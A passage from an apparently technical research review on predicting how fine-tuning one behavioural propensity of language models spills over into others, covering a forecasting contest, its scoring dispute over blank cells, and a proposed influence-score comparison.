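These results come from one training run for each combination of model, method and propensity. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of 240 runs because training had failed to change the intended propensity. The example replies contained hints about many traits besides the intended one, so some of the spillover may reflect what was in the data rather than how the models generalized.

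### The forecasting contest

Before publishing these results, the group invited outsiders to predict them. Entrants could submit either a table of predicted effects or a written theory of how spillover works, which Claude turned into predictions. The contest covered training that increased each propensity and training that reduced it, for a total of 2 × 24 × 24 cells. An entry's score was the average of its rank correlations for the two kinds of training. megasilverfist (2026), a member of the group, announced the outcome in November in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*.

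The highest possible score was 0.85, and a score within 0.05 of zero meant an entry contained no information. An outside entry called Quine came first with 0.36, but it had left 672 cells blank. The contest's designer had intended blanks to count as predictions of zero spillover, but the scoring program ignored them. Under the intended rule, Quine scored 0.28 and fell to fifth of 16 entries. One of the group's own forecasts, based on human psychology, then led with 0.30. The lowest entries scored 0.19.

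Ignoring blank cells favors an entrant who answers only the easy questions. Counting them as zero treats them as predictions of "no change", when the entrant may have meant "I don't know". Scoring every entry on only the cells that Quine filled would show whether Quine's predictions were better or its questions were easier. According to megasilverfist, the differences among the leading entries were within the margin of error, so the dispute over blanks affects who won more than what we can learn about forecasting from the contest.

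Under either rule, the entries were clearly better than chance but far from the maximum. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation a forecast accounts for, so a score of 0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ranks, while a score of 0.85 would account for about 72%. The best theories captured roughly an eighth of what was predictable, or about a sixth if Quine's higher score stands.

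Results from training other models predicted the spillover with a correlation of 0.71, so it was not random. Developers can therefore learn a good deal about side effects by running experiments, but no theory of how models generalize came close to replacing them.

### The missing comparison with influence scores

Hunter and colleagues did not test influence scores or any other form of data attribution as a predictor. Wang and colleagues compared their method with keywords, a language-model judge and random activations. The MATS study comes closest to a comparison with influence functions. In it, activation differences were more consistent than gradients with respect to activations, but those gradients, like the faster versions of Concept Influence, leave out much of the influence formula.

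Coalson et al. and Paulo et al. used filtering experiments to test whether influence scores carry over between models, but neither group tried to forecast how much a new dataset would change a disposition.

The 24-propensity experiment would be a good place to try this. A researcher could compute one query gradient for each propensity from the untrained model, using rated replies as the Bergson library does, and compare it with the gradients of the 50 training examples for every other propensity. Each model would need 24 query gradients and 1,200 training gradients, far fewer than the millions computed in studies of pretraining data. Hunter and colleagues have published their code and data, and their result with a simple system prompt, 0.58, provides a baseline.
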